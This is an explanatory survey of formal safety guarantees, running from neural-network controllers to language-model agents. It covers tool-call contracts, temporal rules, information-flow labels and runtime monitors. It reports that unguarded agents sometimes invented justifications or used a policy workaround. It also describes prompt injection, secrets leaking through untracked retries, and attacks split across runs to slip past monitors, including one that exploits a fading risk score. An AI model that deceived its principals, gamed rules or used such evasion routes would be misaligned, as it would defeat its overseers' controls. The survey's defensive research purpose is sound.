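*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual competition for closed-loop proofs. Four tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, and the set of problems they solved barely changed. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, and the tools have to cover periods of 0.4 to 40 seconds.

Even these small problems can be difficult. The tool CORA took 33 seconds to prove that a quadrotor reaches and holds its target altitude. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the initial ranges were a hundred times narrower. Nobody solved the spacecraft docking problem, which has only four state variables and lasts 40 seconds. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues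 attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, a curved limit on speed that depends on distance.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. The result can also depend on how the controller's timing is modelled. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its target when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, found a violation, but it analysed a different system, in which the controller reacts continuously.

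### Certificates for random systems

Reachability analysis determines whether a system can enter a bad state. If the wind or another random disturbance can occasionally be very strong, the system often can, so a useful guarantee has to bound the probability instead. A supermartingale certificate bounds this probability for runs of any length.

The certificate is a function V that gives every state a number that is never negative, small at the start and large in dangerous states. From any state, the expected value of V after the next step must be no higher than its current value. A random quantity with this property is called a supermartingale. If a run starts with V equal to V₀, then

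> P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V₀ / λ

To see why, suppose each run stops when V first reaches λ. Because V never rises in expectation, its average when the runs stop is at most V₀. V is at least λ in the runs that reached λ and at least zero in the others, so λ times the probability of reaching λ is at most V₀.

Suppose a drone hovers 10 meters from a line it must not cross. Each second, a gust moves it one meter towards the line with probability 1/3, and otherwise it moves one meter away. Let x be how far it has moved towards the line, and let V = 2ˣ. The expected value after one second is

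> (1/3) · 2ˣ⁺¹ + (2/3) · 2ˣ⁻¹ = 2ˣ

so V never rises in expectation. It starts at 1 and is 1,024 at the line, so the chance that the drone ever crosses it, over an unlimited time, is at most 1 in 1,024. The quality of the bound depends on the function. V = 1.5ˣ is also a valid certificate but gives a bound of only 1.7%, and V = 3ˣ isn't valid because it rises in expectation.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a fixed positive failure rate makes eventual failure certain, because the drone tends to drift away from the line and the danger falls with time. If a wall behind the drone kept it from drifting away, the expected value of V at x = 0 would rise from 1 to 4/3, and the certificate would fail. No other function would work either, because the drone would keep getting new chances to cross the line and would eventually do so with probability 1.

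#### Learning the certificate

Finding a suitable V by hand is hard for a complicated system. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner and colleagues used neural networks as certificates that a system reaches a target region with probability 1, but these gave no bound on the danger along the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added one. To prove that the system reaches its target without entering danger with probability at least p, their V must meet four conditions:

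- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 in every initial state.
- It is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at every step, until the system reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p).

For p = 90%, V has to be at least 10 in unsafe states, so the inequality limits the chance of entering one to 10%. The steady fall in V ensures that the run doesn't wander forever. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the system reaches the target.

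One program trains the controller and V together, and another checks the conditions. The checker can't test infinitely many states, so it tests the points of a grid against a stricter version of the last condition. If they pass, the original condition also holds between the points, because there are limits on how fast the networks and the dynamics can change. Any state that fails is added to the training data.

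The highest verified probabilities on three small tasks were 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for obstacle avoidance. Žikelić and colleagues also tried to certify three briefly trained controllers. They failed on all three when the controllers were fixed, but when the program could also adjust the controller, it certified two, at 96.7% and 80.9%. This difficulty seems common. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which learns certificates for continuous-time systems, reports that existing controllers often fail to reach a high certified probability, so developers have to keep retraining them.

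### A random or an adversarial environment

The drone's bound depends on the assumed gust probability. If the true probability is 0.4 instead of 1/3, the chance of ever crossing the line is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or 1.7%, about 18 times the certified bound. If an opponent controlled the wind completely, the drone would cross the line after ten seconds.

There are useful models in between. Suppose an opponent sees the drone's position and chooses the gust probability every second, up to a limit of 1/3. The expected value of V = 2ˣ doesn't rise whatever the opponent chooses, so the bound of 1 in 1,024 still holds. Such a bound needs only a limit on the probabilities, which is easier to justify than their exact values.

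Julian and Kochenderfer used both kinds of model for one system. They designed their controllers with a random model in which the intruder's and pilot's accelerations or turn rates took an average value half the time and each extreme a quarter of the time. Their reachability proof had to rule out every possible collision, however unlikely, so they had to restrict the aircraft more tightly to prove safety. The vertical system remained provably safe when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not 6. For the horizontal system, the design allowed the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree per second, but the first proof held only for an intruder flying straight. After they retrained the networks to issue more alerts, the proof held for deviations of 0.2 degrees per second.

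A controller can't guarantee safety if the environment can do anything. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that an intruder aircraft that can maneuver as well as the ownship (the aircraft being controlled) can chase it into a collision. The limits assumed for the environment must therefore be wide enough to include what will really happen and narrow enough for a safe response to exist.

In the vertical collision benchmark of the 2026 competition, the safety result depends on how the pilot is modelled. At one of the initial climb rates, the tools proved that the aircraft stays clear for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a near collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

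A random model suits disturbances that engineers can measure, such as sensor noise or wind, but an adversarial model is better for people who react to the system, since an attacker has no reason to follow a measured distribution.

### What blocks the transfer to language-model agents

Agents fit naturally into control theory. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) treats the language model as the controller and the software around it as the plant, meaning the system being controlled. But the proofs above depend on features that most agents lack.

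These methods need a state with few dimensions. Bak and Tran's rounded state has five numbers, and a grid with ten cells for each of twelve numbers would have a trillion cells. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the state of a language-model agent is its whole interaction history. The history grows with every step, so a run never returns to an earlier state, and the reachable set would never stop changing, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's did.

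These methods also need nearby states to behave alike. Boxes, rounding and grid checks all use the result at one point to draw conclusions about its neighbors, which works because a drone one foot further left is in nearly the same situation. Text has no comparable notion of distance. "Do not delete the backup" and "Do now delete the backup" differ by one letter but require opposite actions.

A verifier could look at the model's internal activations instead, since these are numbers. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns a safe region in activation space and steers responses towards it using a control barrier function, a condition that keeps a system inside a safe set. The paper states that this gives no worst-case guarantee, because the method learns the region from finite data and activations that look safe at one layer can still lead to unsafe text after the later layers and decoding.

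The largest obstacle is that no equations predict the contents of a web page, the error message from an unfamiliar program or a colleague's reply in the way that speed and heading predict an aircraft's next position. A random model of an agent's environment would need probabilities for these responses. An adversarial model that allows every response would leave many tasks with no safe course of action, as with the intruder that can outmaneuver the ownship. The *Controller-Agnostic* paper proposes building its model from logs of what agents did, but whether such a model can cover an open world is disputed.

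Closed-loop verification of a language model is possible when the environment is small and fully specified. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each task as a Markov decision process, a list of states and actions with the probability of each next state. The method prompts the model in each state, and the model's answer determines the action. This produces a Markov chain, which the model checker Storm can analyze exactly. The method produced verifiable chains for every model, but the models generally chose worse actions than small networks trained for the task. Running the language models took most of the time. The smallest, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, took the longest, probably because it reasons before it answers.

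These models were memoryless, meaning that each choice depended only on the current state. An agent that reads its own history needs a separate state for every history, so the number of states can multiply with each step even in a small environment.

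## Guarantees stated on an agent's tool calls

The program that carries out a language model's tool calls can also block them. If it blocks every payment above $1,000, no such payment goes out, whatever the prompt, decoding rule, random draws or length of the run. This holds provided that every call passes through the program and the program has no bugs. The proof concerns a few lines of ordinary code and assumes the model can write anything, so it doesn't need a compact description of the agent's state or equations for how web pages and people respond. In the template for a full guarantee, δ is 0 and E contains every possible environment.

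The specification can mention only the tools the agent calls, their arguments and their results, because the program has access to nothing else. It can forbid payments above $1,000, for example, but not payments to fraudsters.

### What a rule can constrain

A tool contract constrains a single call. The arguments must meet its precondition before the tool runs, and the result must meet its postcondition afterwards. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool that requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and must return a confirmation number. A contract does not depend on earlier calls, so an agent could respect the $1,000 limit and still send fifty payments of $900.

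Temporal rules constrain the order of calls. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that moves meetings to resolve calendar clashes and emails the people affected. One rule requires the agent to send each attendee one email directly after every change to an event.

Information-flow rules constrain which data may reach which calls. For the same calendar agent, the rules are that no email may contain data its recipient isn't entitled to see, and that anything the agent derives from private data stays at least as private. Private data can leak even without an attacker. For example, a user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. Doshi and colleagues wrote a formal model of such an agent and searched it with Alloy, a tool that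 examines every run up to a fixed length. Alloy found leaks without the rules and none with them, but the search didn't cover longer runs or a working agent.

A program that can only block an agent's tool calls can enforce a rule that something must never happen, but not a rule that something must eventually happen. For example, it can stop the agent from sending a forbidden email, but it can't make the agent send a required one. Blocking can also leave the agent unable to work out what to do next, so that it fails its task without breaking any rule.

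### Contracts and a plan checked in advance

He and colleagues built Soteria to deal with both problems. A language model translates a company's written policy and tool descriptions into contracts and logical rules, and people then check the translation. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24 rules for an airline's service desk, 33 for a retailer's, and 41 for 43 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark that involve files, documents and a command line.

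For each request, a model writes a plan of tool calls, with branches that depend on their results. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that every call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the policy. Suppose a plan for cancelling a flight booking looks up the booking, works out how long ago the customer made it, and cancels it if this was within 24 hours. The policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The plan omits this check, so the proof fails before any tool has run. The model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.

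The model that carries out the task may still depart from the plan. A monitor checks each proposed call, together with all earlier calls, against the rules and blocks any call that would break one. After a block, the plan shows the agent a permitted way forward. The guarantee comes from the monitor. In an experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks, there were 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified plan, and 12 when the verified plan had reusable parts. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero.

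There were no violations in 207 tasks with any of four models. This is partly true by construction, because the rules that define a violation are the ones the monitor enforces. He and colleagues also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while they audited the results. The more informative figures are the tasks completed, here with Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | No enforcement, all completed | No enforcement, completed without a violation | Soteria |
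|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On Toolathlon, enforcement reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a third. On the service tasks, planning gained more completed tasks than blocking calls lost, mainly because Opus without a plan often handed the customer to a human instead of making a permitted change. These figures come from one attempt per task. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% and AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, completed 48.0%, a difference well within the noise. Planning also makes each task more expensive. With Opus, the airline tasks averaged $0.80 each, compared with $0.32 without enforcement.

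Soteria's proofs about plans assume that the contracts describe the tools correctly. If a result contradicts a postcondition, the monitor aborts the run, but by then the tool has acted. The rules must also capture what the policy means. In one run without enforcement, an agent upgraded a ticket to business class, which makes a booking eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled the booking. He and colleagues say that the policy does not permit this workaround. The monitor would have stopped that run because the agent did not check for flown flights. But an agent that upgraded the ticket, looked up the booking again, checked for flown flights and then cancelled would apparently satisfy both cancellation rules they list.

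### Rules about order and unfinished duties

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) expresses its rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually, or not until something else has happened. For an agent that books business trips, one rule forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance. Another forbids flights on a route once the check has returned less than 500 km, and a third requires the agent to eventually book the trip. MENTOR applies the rules to each route separately, so checking one route doesn't permit a booking on another.

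Before any task starts, MENTOR turns the rules into a game on a finite graph, in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. At each point, an algorithm marks the calls that break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable, and the calls that bring the agent closer to finishing its duties. The algorithm doesn't need probabilities for the environment. During a run, MENTOR blocks the unsafe calls and suggests a permitted one. If a call's argument is the problem, a constraint solver looks for a value that the rules allow. For instance, it suggests economy class when the user has given no urgent reason for business class, a reason that unguarded agents often invented.

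MENTOR also blocks the agent from ending a task while a duty is open. An agent that never fulfils the duty would run forever, so in the main benchmark the block ends after 25 calls. Rules of the form "never" still hold after that, but the agent can end the task without fulfilling the duty.

Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs. With enforcement, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64% on airline tasks and from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. Enforcement therefore did not reduce task completion for these models by this measure, but the best result for either model in any domain was 77%, so many tasks still failed at least once.

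If MENTOR has access to a model's next-token probabilities, it can also apply the rules during decoding, by giving probability zero to tokens that could only lead to a forbidden tool. For Llama 3.1, a small model that often failed to follow written advice, this raised the success rate from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. These restrictions don't ensure compliance by themselves, because they apply to each argument separately and two permitted values can form a forbidden combination. MENTOR therefore still checks the finished call.

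### Where untrusted data may go

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to limit the damage without recognizing such text. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. The interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

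CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes gaps in it. If a secret determines whether a program changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the program changes it but not when the program leaves it alone, although the unchanged value reveals just as much. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that it does not track. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

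LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label such as "secret" or "untrusted". Anything computed from a labelled value inherits the label, and so does anything the program does because of one. The central theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that secret inputs don't affect public outputs. Since a language model samples its text, the theorem compares probabilities. Two runs that differ only in a secret each have a list of probabilities, one for every result that a public observer could see, leaving out the cases where the program never finishes. The theorem states that some third list, with a total of at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as either run does.

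Suppose the program prints "done" with probability 0.9 for one secret and 0.7 for another, and otherwise never finishes. The theorem allows this because the third list can assign 0.9 to "done". If the program instead prints "yes" with probability 0.9 for the first secret and "no" with probability 0.7 for the second, the third list would need a total of 1.6, so no LLMbda program can behave this way. A secret can influence whether a program finishes, but very little else. If the program always finishes, the two lists must be identical.

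The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and assumes nothing about what the model writes. Garby and colleagues proved it in Lean, a proof checker, and the proofs apply directly to the interpreter that calls the model, which is also written in Lean. The guarantee depends on the developer labeling every data source correctly and putting a check in front of every sensitive tool. It also assumes that all data sources are part of the program. In the experiments, the bank account and files were simulated inside the program.

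Some ordinary requests, such as paying the bill in a file, break a strict rule against untrusted data. LLMbda therefore has a command, `endorse`, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, but endorsement does remove the protection against a false bill. Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The table shows the share that succeeded when no attack was present.

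| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

In these reruns, CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved the number of completed tasks, a much larger reduction than the earlier accounts suggest. Because the sample is small, each figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points or more, but the gap between the last two rows is large for both models.

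Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks were on the same task, in which the user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement the attack fails, but so does the task when the file is genuine. The total overstates how well the labels work, because two thirds of the combinations of task and attack needed calls that the agent's program would never contain. Even a perfect record on the 47 combinations that did test the labels supports only a claim of at least 92.4% resistance.

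### Where the randomness returns

The guarantees so far are exact because the rules refer to fields that a program can read, such as an amount, an account number or a label. When a rule depends on what a text means, a model usually has to interpret the text. MENTOR uses a second language model, the labeler, to turn the user's request and any free-text results into formal events. If the distance check returns a sentence, the labeler decides whether it means more or less than 500 km. If the labeler is wrong, the logic still applies the rule correctly, but to an incorrect event.

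If a run depends on three such labels, each wrong with probability 0.1%, then by the sum rule the agent could break the intended rule in up to 0.3% of runs, even though the checker never makes a mistake. The 0.1% has to be estimated from a sample of labelled texts, so the guarantee becomes a confidence bound. That bound is subject to the rule of three and assumes that the sample resembles real use. An attacker who writes the text that the labeler reads can break that assumption.

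Anand and colleagues tried several labelers in a test domain based on a video game. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, the small model Qwen3 passed all three runs on 80% of tasks. With small open models that had not been trained as labelers, it did so on between 2% and 7%. This is worse than no enforcement, since the unguarded agent had passed all five runs on 33%. Fine-tuning a small model on GPT-4.1's labels recovered most of the loss. On retail tasks, the choice of labeler hardly mattered.

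If a written policy is translated into logic incorrectly, the wrong rule is wrong in every run, so sampling more runs and scoring them by the same rules will never reveal it. With rules written by Claude Opus 5, Qwen3 passed all three runs on 64% of tasks in one domain, but only 34% with rules from a Claude Sonnet model. MENTOR tests its translations on example runs that another model has labelled as compliant or not, and Anand and colleagues state that agreement on these examples doesn't prove that the rules capture the policy manual.

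People can review the rules, as they did for Soteria, but they miss errors too. A benchmark's scoring rules can also be wrong. One benchmark that Anand and colleagues examined did not check the arguments of tool calls. Of the patient-registration runs it counted as successes for unguarded Qwen3, 68% had registered a patient with details that contradicted the agent's own lookups.

Soteria limits one of these risks by putting a checkable condition on the model's answer. For example, a plan can ask a model to choose flights, and a program then checks that they have enough seats. If repeated attempts fail the check, the run halts. The run therefore continues only with flights that have enough seats, although nothing ensures that they suit the passenger.

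### Harm assembled over several runs

Each monitor described so far keeps a record of earlier calls only within one run. Some agents work in a loop, where a person sets one goal and the agent finds tasks, carries them out and saves notes over many runs. Their notes, files and task queues persist between runs, but most safeguards reset each time. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can divide a plan across runs so that each run looks ordinary.

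A proven limit applies to any monitor that sees only what happens inside the runs. If a series of runs under attack gives the monitor the same inputs, with the same probabilities, as an ordinary series, the monitor raises an alarm equally often in both. A monitor that catches 95% of these attacks therefore also raises a false alarm in 95% of ordinary series, however capable it is. Evidence from outside the runs, such as a record that somebody has already rejected a request, can perfectly distinguish attacks from ordinary series if it always appears in attacks and never otherwise.

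The proof is short, since equal inputs must lead to equal alarms. In such cases a developer needs to keep more evidence, because a better classifier won't help. It is unclear how often real attacks meet the condition. Wu and colleagues note that starting a new run isn't enough to meet it, because notes the agent recalls from earlier runs may reveal the attack.

LoopHarness keeps records across runs, including rejected requests, permissions, a tamper-evident log of the agent's memory and a risk score. If a developer lets the score fade between runs, attacks can get through. In one test, a suspicious event raised the score to 0.8, and the score kept 70% of its value after each run. The system blocked risky tasks while the score was at least 0.5. After one quiet run the score was 0.56, and the system blocked the task every time. After two quiet runs it was 0.39, and the attack succeeded in 97%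 of cases. When the score could not fade, the attack never succeeded.

#### A bound that doesn't grow with the number of runs

LoopHarness also limits the total number of irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions, that the operator has not authorized. Over any number of runs, the expected total is at most

> B + m − 1 + m/δ_M

where m is the most irreversible actions that one run can contain. B is a budget for actions that break the written rules or come with evidence of an attack. The system stops the loop when the count reaches B. Since it checks the count after each task, the count can be at most B − 1 before the last task, which adds at most m more. This accounts for B + m − 1, and no model is involved in that part.

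The last term covers unauthorized actions that the written rules allow. The quantity δ_M is the smallest probability, over all possible histories, that a checking step catches a run containing such an action and stops the loop. The expected number of such runs is therefore at most 1/δ_M, and each contains at most m such actions.

With B = 3 and m = 2, the bound is 8 actions when δ_M = 0.5 and 204 when δ_M = 0.01. The bound does not depend on the number of runs because the loop stops after a detection, not because later runs are safer. Even 8 actions would be unacceptable if one wrong payment could ruin a company. The theorem also takes δ_M as an assumption, which is as demanding as the premise of the product rule.

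Wu and colleagues then tested five kinds of attack with no suspicious wording, on 200 tasks each. The attacks succeeded in 88.4% to 97.6% of cases against five weaker configurations and in 0.1% against LoopHarness, which completed 96.9% of the matching harmless tasks. The gap is large partly because each kind of attack breaks a rule that one component of LoopHarness was built to enforce, and most of the weaker configurations had no record that would reveal the violation. Removing the relevant component raised the success rate to between 96% and 97.5%. The result is therefore good evidence that the components enforce their rules, but weaker evidence about attacks they weren't designed to stop. On a separate set of tasks with more visible attacks, the attack success rate after 20 runs was 6.2% with an ordinary safeguard and 0% with LoopHarness.

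If a risk score never fades, a false alarm could also stop useful work until somebody restarts the system. LoopHarness gives people no way to clear a suspicion, and in a test that isolated this effect, it completed all the tasks in a series 0% of the time.

### Permitted text that misleads

Suppose a payment agent emails a supplier that it has paid an invoice, when the transfer has failed. The contract allows the email because the supplier is an approved recipient, the temporal rule allows it because it follows a payment call, and the information-flow rule allows it because it contains no secret or untrusted data. But the supplier may ship goods that nobody has paid for. Keeping a record of earlier runs doesn't help either, because the harm comes from a single false statement.

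Anand and colleagues say that MENTOR acts only on tool calls and cannot ensure that an agent's natural-language output is correct. Garby and colleagues, looking at attacks, report that four independently built defences still failed in the same few ways, such as when the agent followed a false document that the user had told it to obey. They take this as a limit of information-flow methods in general, because the labels these methods use record where data came from and not whether it is true.

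A developer can make part of the problem checkable by an exact rule by restricting the text the agent may send. If the agent may send only "Invoice [number]: [status]", a program can require the status to equal the one the payment tool returned. Requiring equality is important because a weaker rule can accept wrong values. One of Soteria's rules requires a refund amount to depend on the result of a booking lookup, and on its own it would also accept twice the correct amount. Doshi and colleagues also suggest pre-approved templates for notification emails. Templates work for receipts and meeting changes, but not for a negotiation with a supplier.

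They also don't prevent a series of true messages from misleading somebody. An agent could report every discount a supplier offers and never mention the late fees. A rule can require a fee field in each message, but only if its author foresaw that the omission would matter. When messages are free prose, a second model can check them for misleading statements, though testers have to measure its error rate, or a person can approve each email before it goes out. Doshi and colleagues would reserve such approval for ambiguous or high-stakes actions, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them carefully.

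## Whether open-world agents need a verified model of their environment

A program can cap an agent's payments at $1,000, but whether the money reaches an honest supplier depends on facts outside the program. Guaranteeing that it does requires some description of how the world responds to the agent. Researchers disagree about whether such a description can be written for an agent that works on the open internet, and about how much safety is possible without one.

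### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that testing alone can't supply it. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
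- A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, should allow too many possibilities rather than too few. Formally, it takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. For example, it might give a probability between 60% and 95% that a supplier answers an email within a day, and the verifier then has to establish safety for every probability in that range. The drone whose opponent could choose the gust probability up to a limit was a simple example of this.

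The term "world model" is used much more loosely elsewhere. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and most of these come with no guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. The three scales are independent, so entries in the same row don't correspond to each other.

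| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
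| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomized tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic with learned components for human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Automated search that also uses internal states |
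| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7 with a known rate of coverage |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the failure probability |
| 10 | | | Sound bound with a proof that people can read |

They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. BEAVER's bounds are at level 9 on this scale, although they concern text and involve no world model. On the world-model scale, the lowest level (0) and the highest (5) both lack a model. At level 0 nobody has stated the assumptions about the world, while at level 5 the guarantee needs no such assumptions. A spending limit that a program enforces on every tool call belongs at level 5.

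### The argument for a world model

The case for a world model has three premises:

1. Harm is a fact about the world and not about tokens.
2. Bounding the probability of harm requires a relation from the agent's actions to their outcomes.
3. That relation must cover everything the real world can do that bears on the harm.

If all three premises are true, a guarantee against harm requires a model of the environment that leaves out nothing relevant. There is a serious objection to each premise.

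#### Harm as a fact about the world

The same delete command can remove a spare copy of a file or the only copy, and the command's text doesn't show which. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, but people usually care about how outcomes relate to inputs. As a starting point, they define an action as harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Applying this definition requires knowing the actual outcome, the default outcome and the outcome a different action would have had.

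One objection to requiring a verified model is that a developer can forbid the actions that usually lead to harm without defining harm. Contracts and information-flow labels on tool calls work this way, and their guarantees hold in every environment as long as all calls pass through the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such guarantees are useful, and their examples include a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens.

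The reply is that these rules cover fewer harms and depend on a world model that nobody has written down. Whoever set the payment limit at $1,000 assumed that smaller payments do little damage, and the proof doesn't cover that assumption. Such rules are acceptable for an agent with a few narrow tools, but they work poorly for one that negotiates with people, because most of the harm it could do would come through messages that no simple rule would forbid.

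#### From actions to outcomes

The objection to the second premise is that a tester can bound the rate of harm without any model, by running the agent in its real environment, counting the harmful runs and applying the rule of three.

The resulting bound holds only while the environment stays as it was during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without trouble. If people get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the record no longer predicts the failure rate. This problem is probably worse for agents, since websites, attackers and other agents adapt to them, and a widely used agent changes its own environment. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that such shifts will occur.

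A tester also cannot measure the rate of a catastrophe by letting it happen, so sampling has to move to a simulation, which is itself a model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for instance, trains a language model to predict how the environments of language agents respond to their actions. This model may be very useful for training, but it is a black-box simulator, at level 1 on the scale above. If one real run in a thousand goes differently from its simulated counterpart, the real failure rate could be 10⁻³ even if no simulated run fails.

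#### Covering everything the world can do

A modeller who is afraid of leaving something out can let the environment do anything. The model then certainly covers the real world, but almost nothing is provable in it. Suppose the specification says that a company's account must never be overdrawn. If the bank may debit any amount at any time, even an agent that does nothing violates it. To prove more, the modeller has to exclude some of the bank's possible behavior:

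| What the model lets the bank do | What a verifier could prove | What would make the model false |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Only facts about the agent's own calls | Nothing |
| Carry out authorized payments, at any time | The account loses no more than the company authorized | A fraudulent or mistaken debit |
| Report the balance correctly and make no other payment before the agent's next one | The agent never overdraws the account | A colleague who pays another bill in between |

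Each row allows a stronger claim than the row above it, but adds one more way the real environment could differ from the model. The example of the intruder aircraft that could outmaneuver the drone involved the same tradeoff.

People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviors for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Somebody will eventually act outside a narrow set, but if the set is wide enough to include a determined fraudster, many ordinary tasks have no provably safe plan.

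The argument therefore holds for claims about outcomes, because they always depend on assuming some limit on what the environment can do. This doesn't mean anyone can show that the assumption is true.

### Whether anyone can verify a model

A proof can show that an agent is safe in a model, but not that the model describes the world. Sceptics think the gap between model and world is too wide for guarantees against the harms that matter most. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and favors a mix of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

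Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a verifier can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, and the agent is safe in the model for n steps, then by the product rule it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

ε is difficult to establish. Someone has to compare the model's predictions with what happens, and by the rule of three, it takes about 3 million correct predictions to support an ε of 10⁻⁶. This is still better than testing the agent directly, because every step tests the model, whether or not anything harmful happens, and the evidence remains useful when the developer replaces the agent.

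But the comparisons cover only the situations that earlier agents reached, and a new agent may seek out others. Suppose an agent chooses among 10,000 plans, of which the model wrongly rates ten as safe. An agent that picked at random would choose one of the ten 0.1% of the time. If the same error also makes those plans score best, an agent that looks for the best-scoring plan will choose one of them every time. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that optimizing for a measure in a specification can break its link with the goal, and this applies just as much to models.

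They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for such plans should be predictable enough to model. This is a good reason to think accurate models are possible, but a weak reason to think people will have them, because an attacker needs to predict only one path that works, while a verifier has to cover all of them.

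Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is right, and a monitor can check explicit assumptions while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose switching to a simpler backup system when observations contradict the model. They also suggest limiting each guarantee to a short period, after which the system has to pass verification again or move to a safe state.

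#### Software environments and the cost of proofs

Software is the most favorable case because the environment is a text with an exact meaning. If an agent's code runs on an operating system, a proof can cover the operating system too, and its specification serves as the environment model. The US defence research agency DARPA showed in its HACMS programme that this can work outside the laboratory. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But such proofs have remained rare because the effort of writing them has grown steeply with the size of the system.

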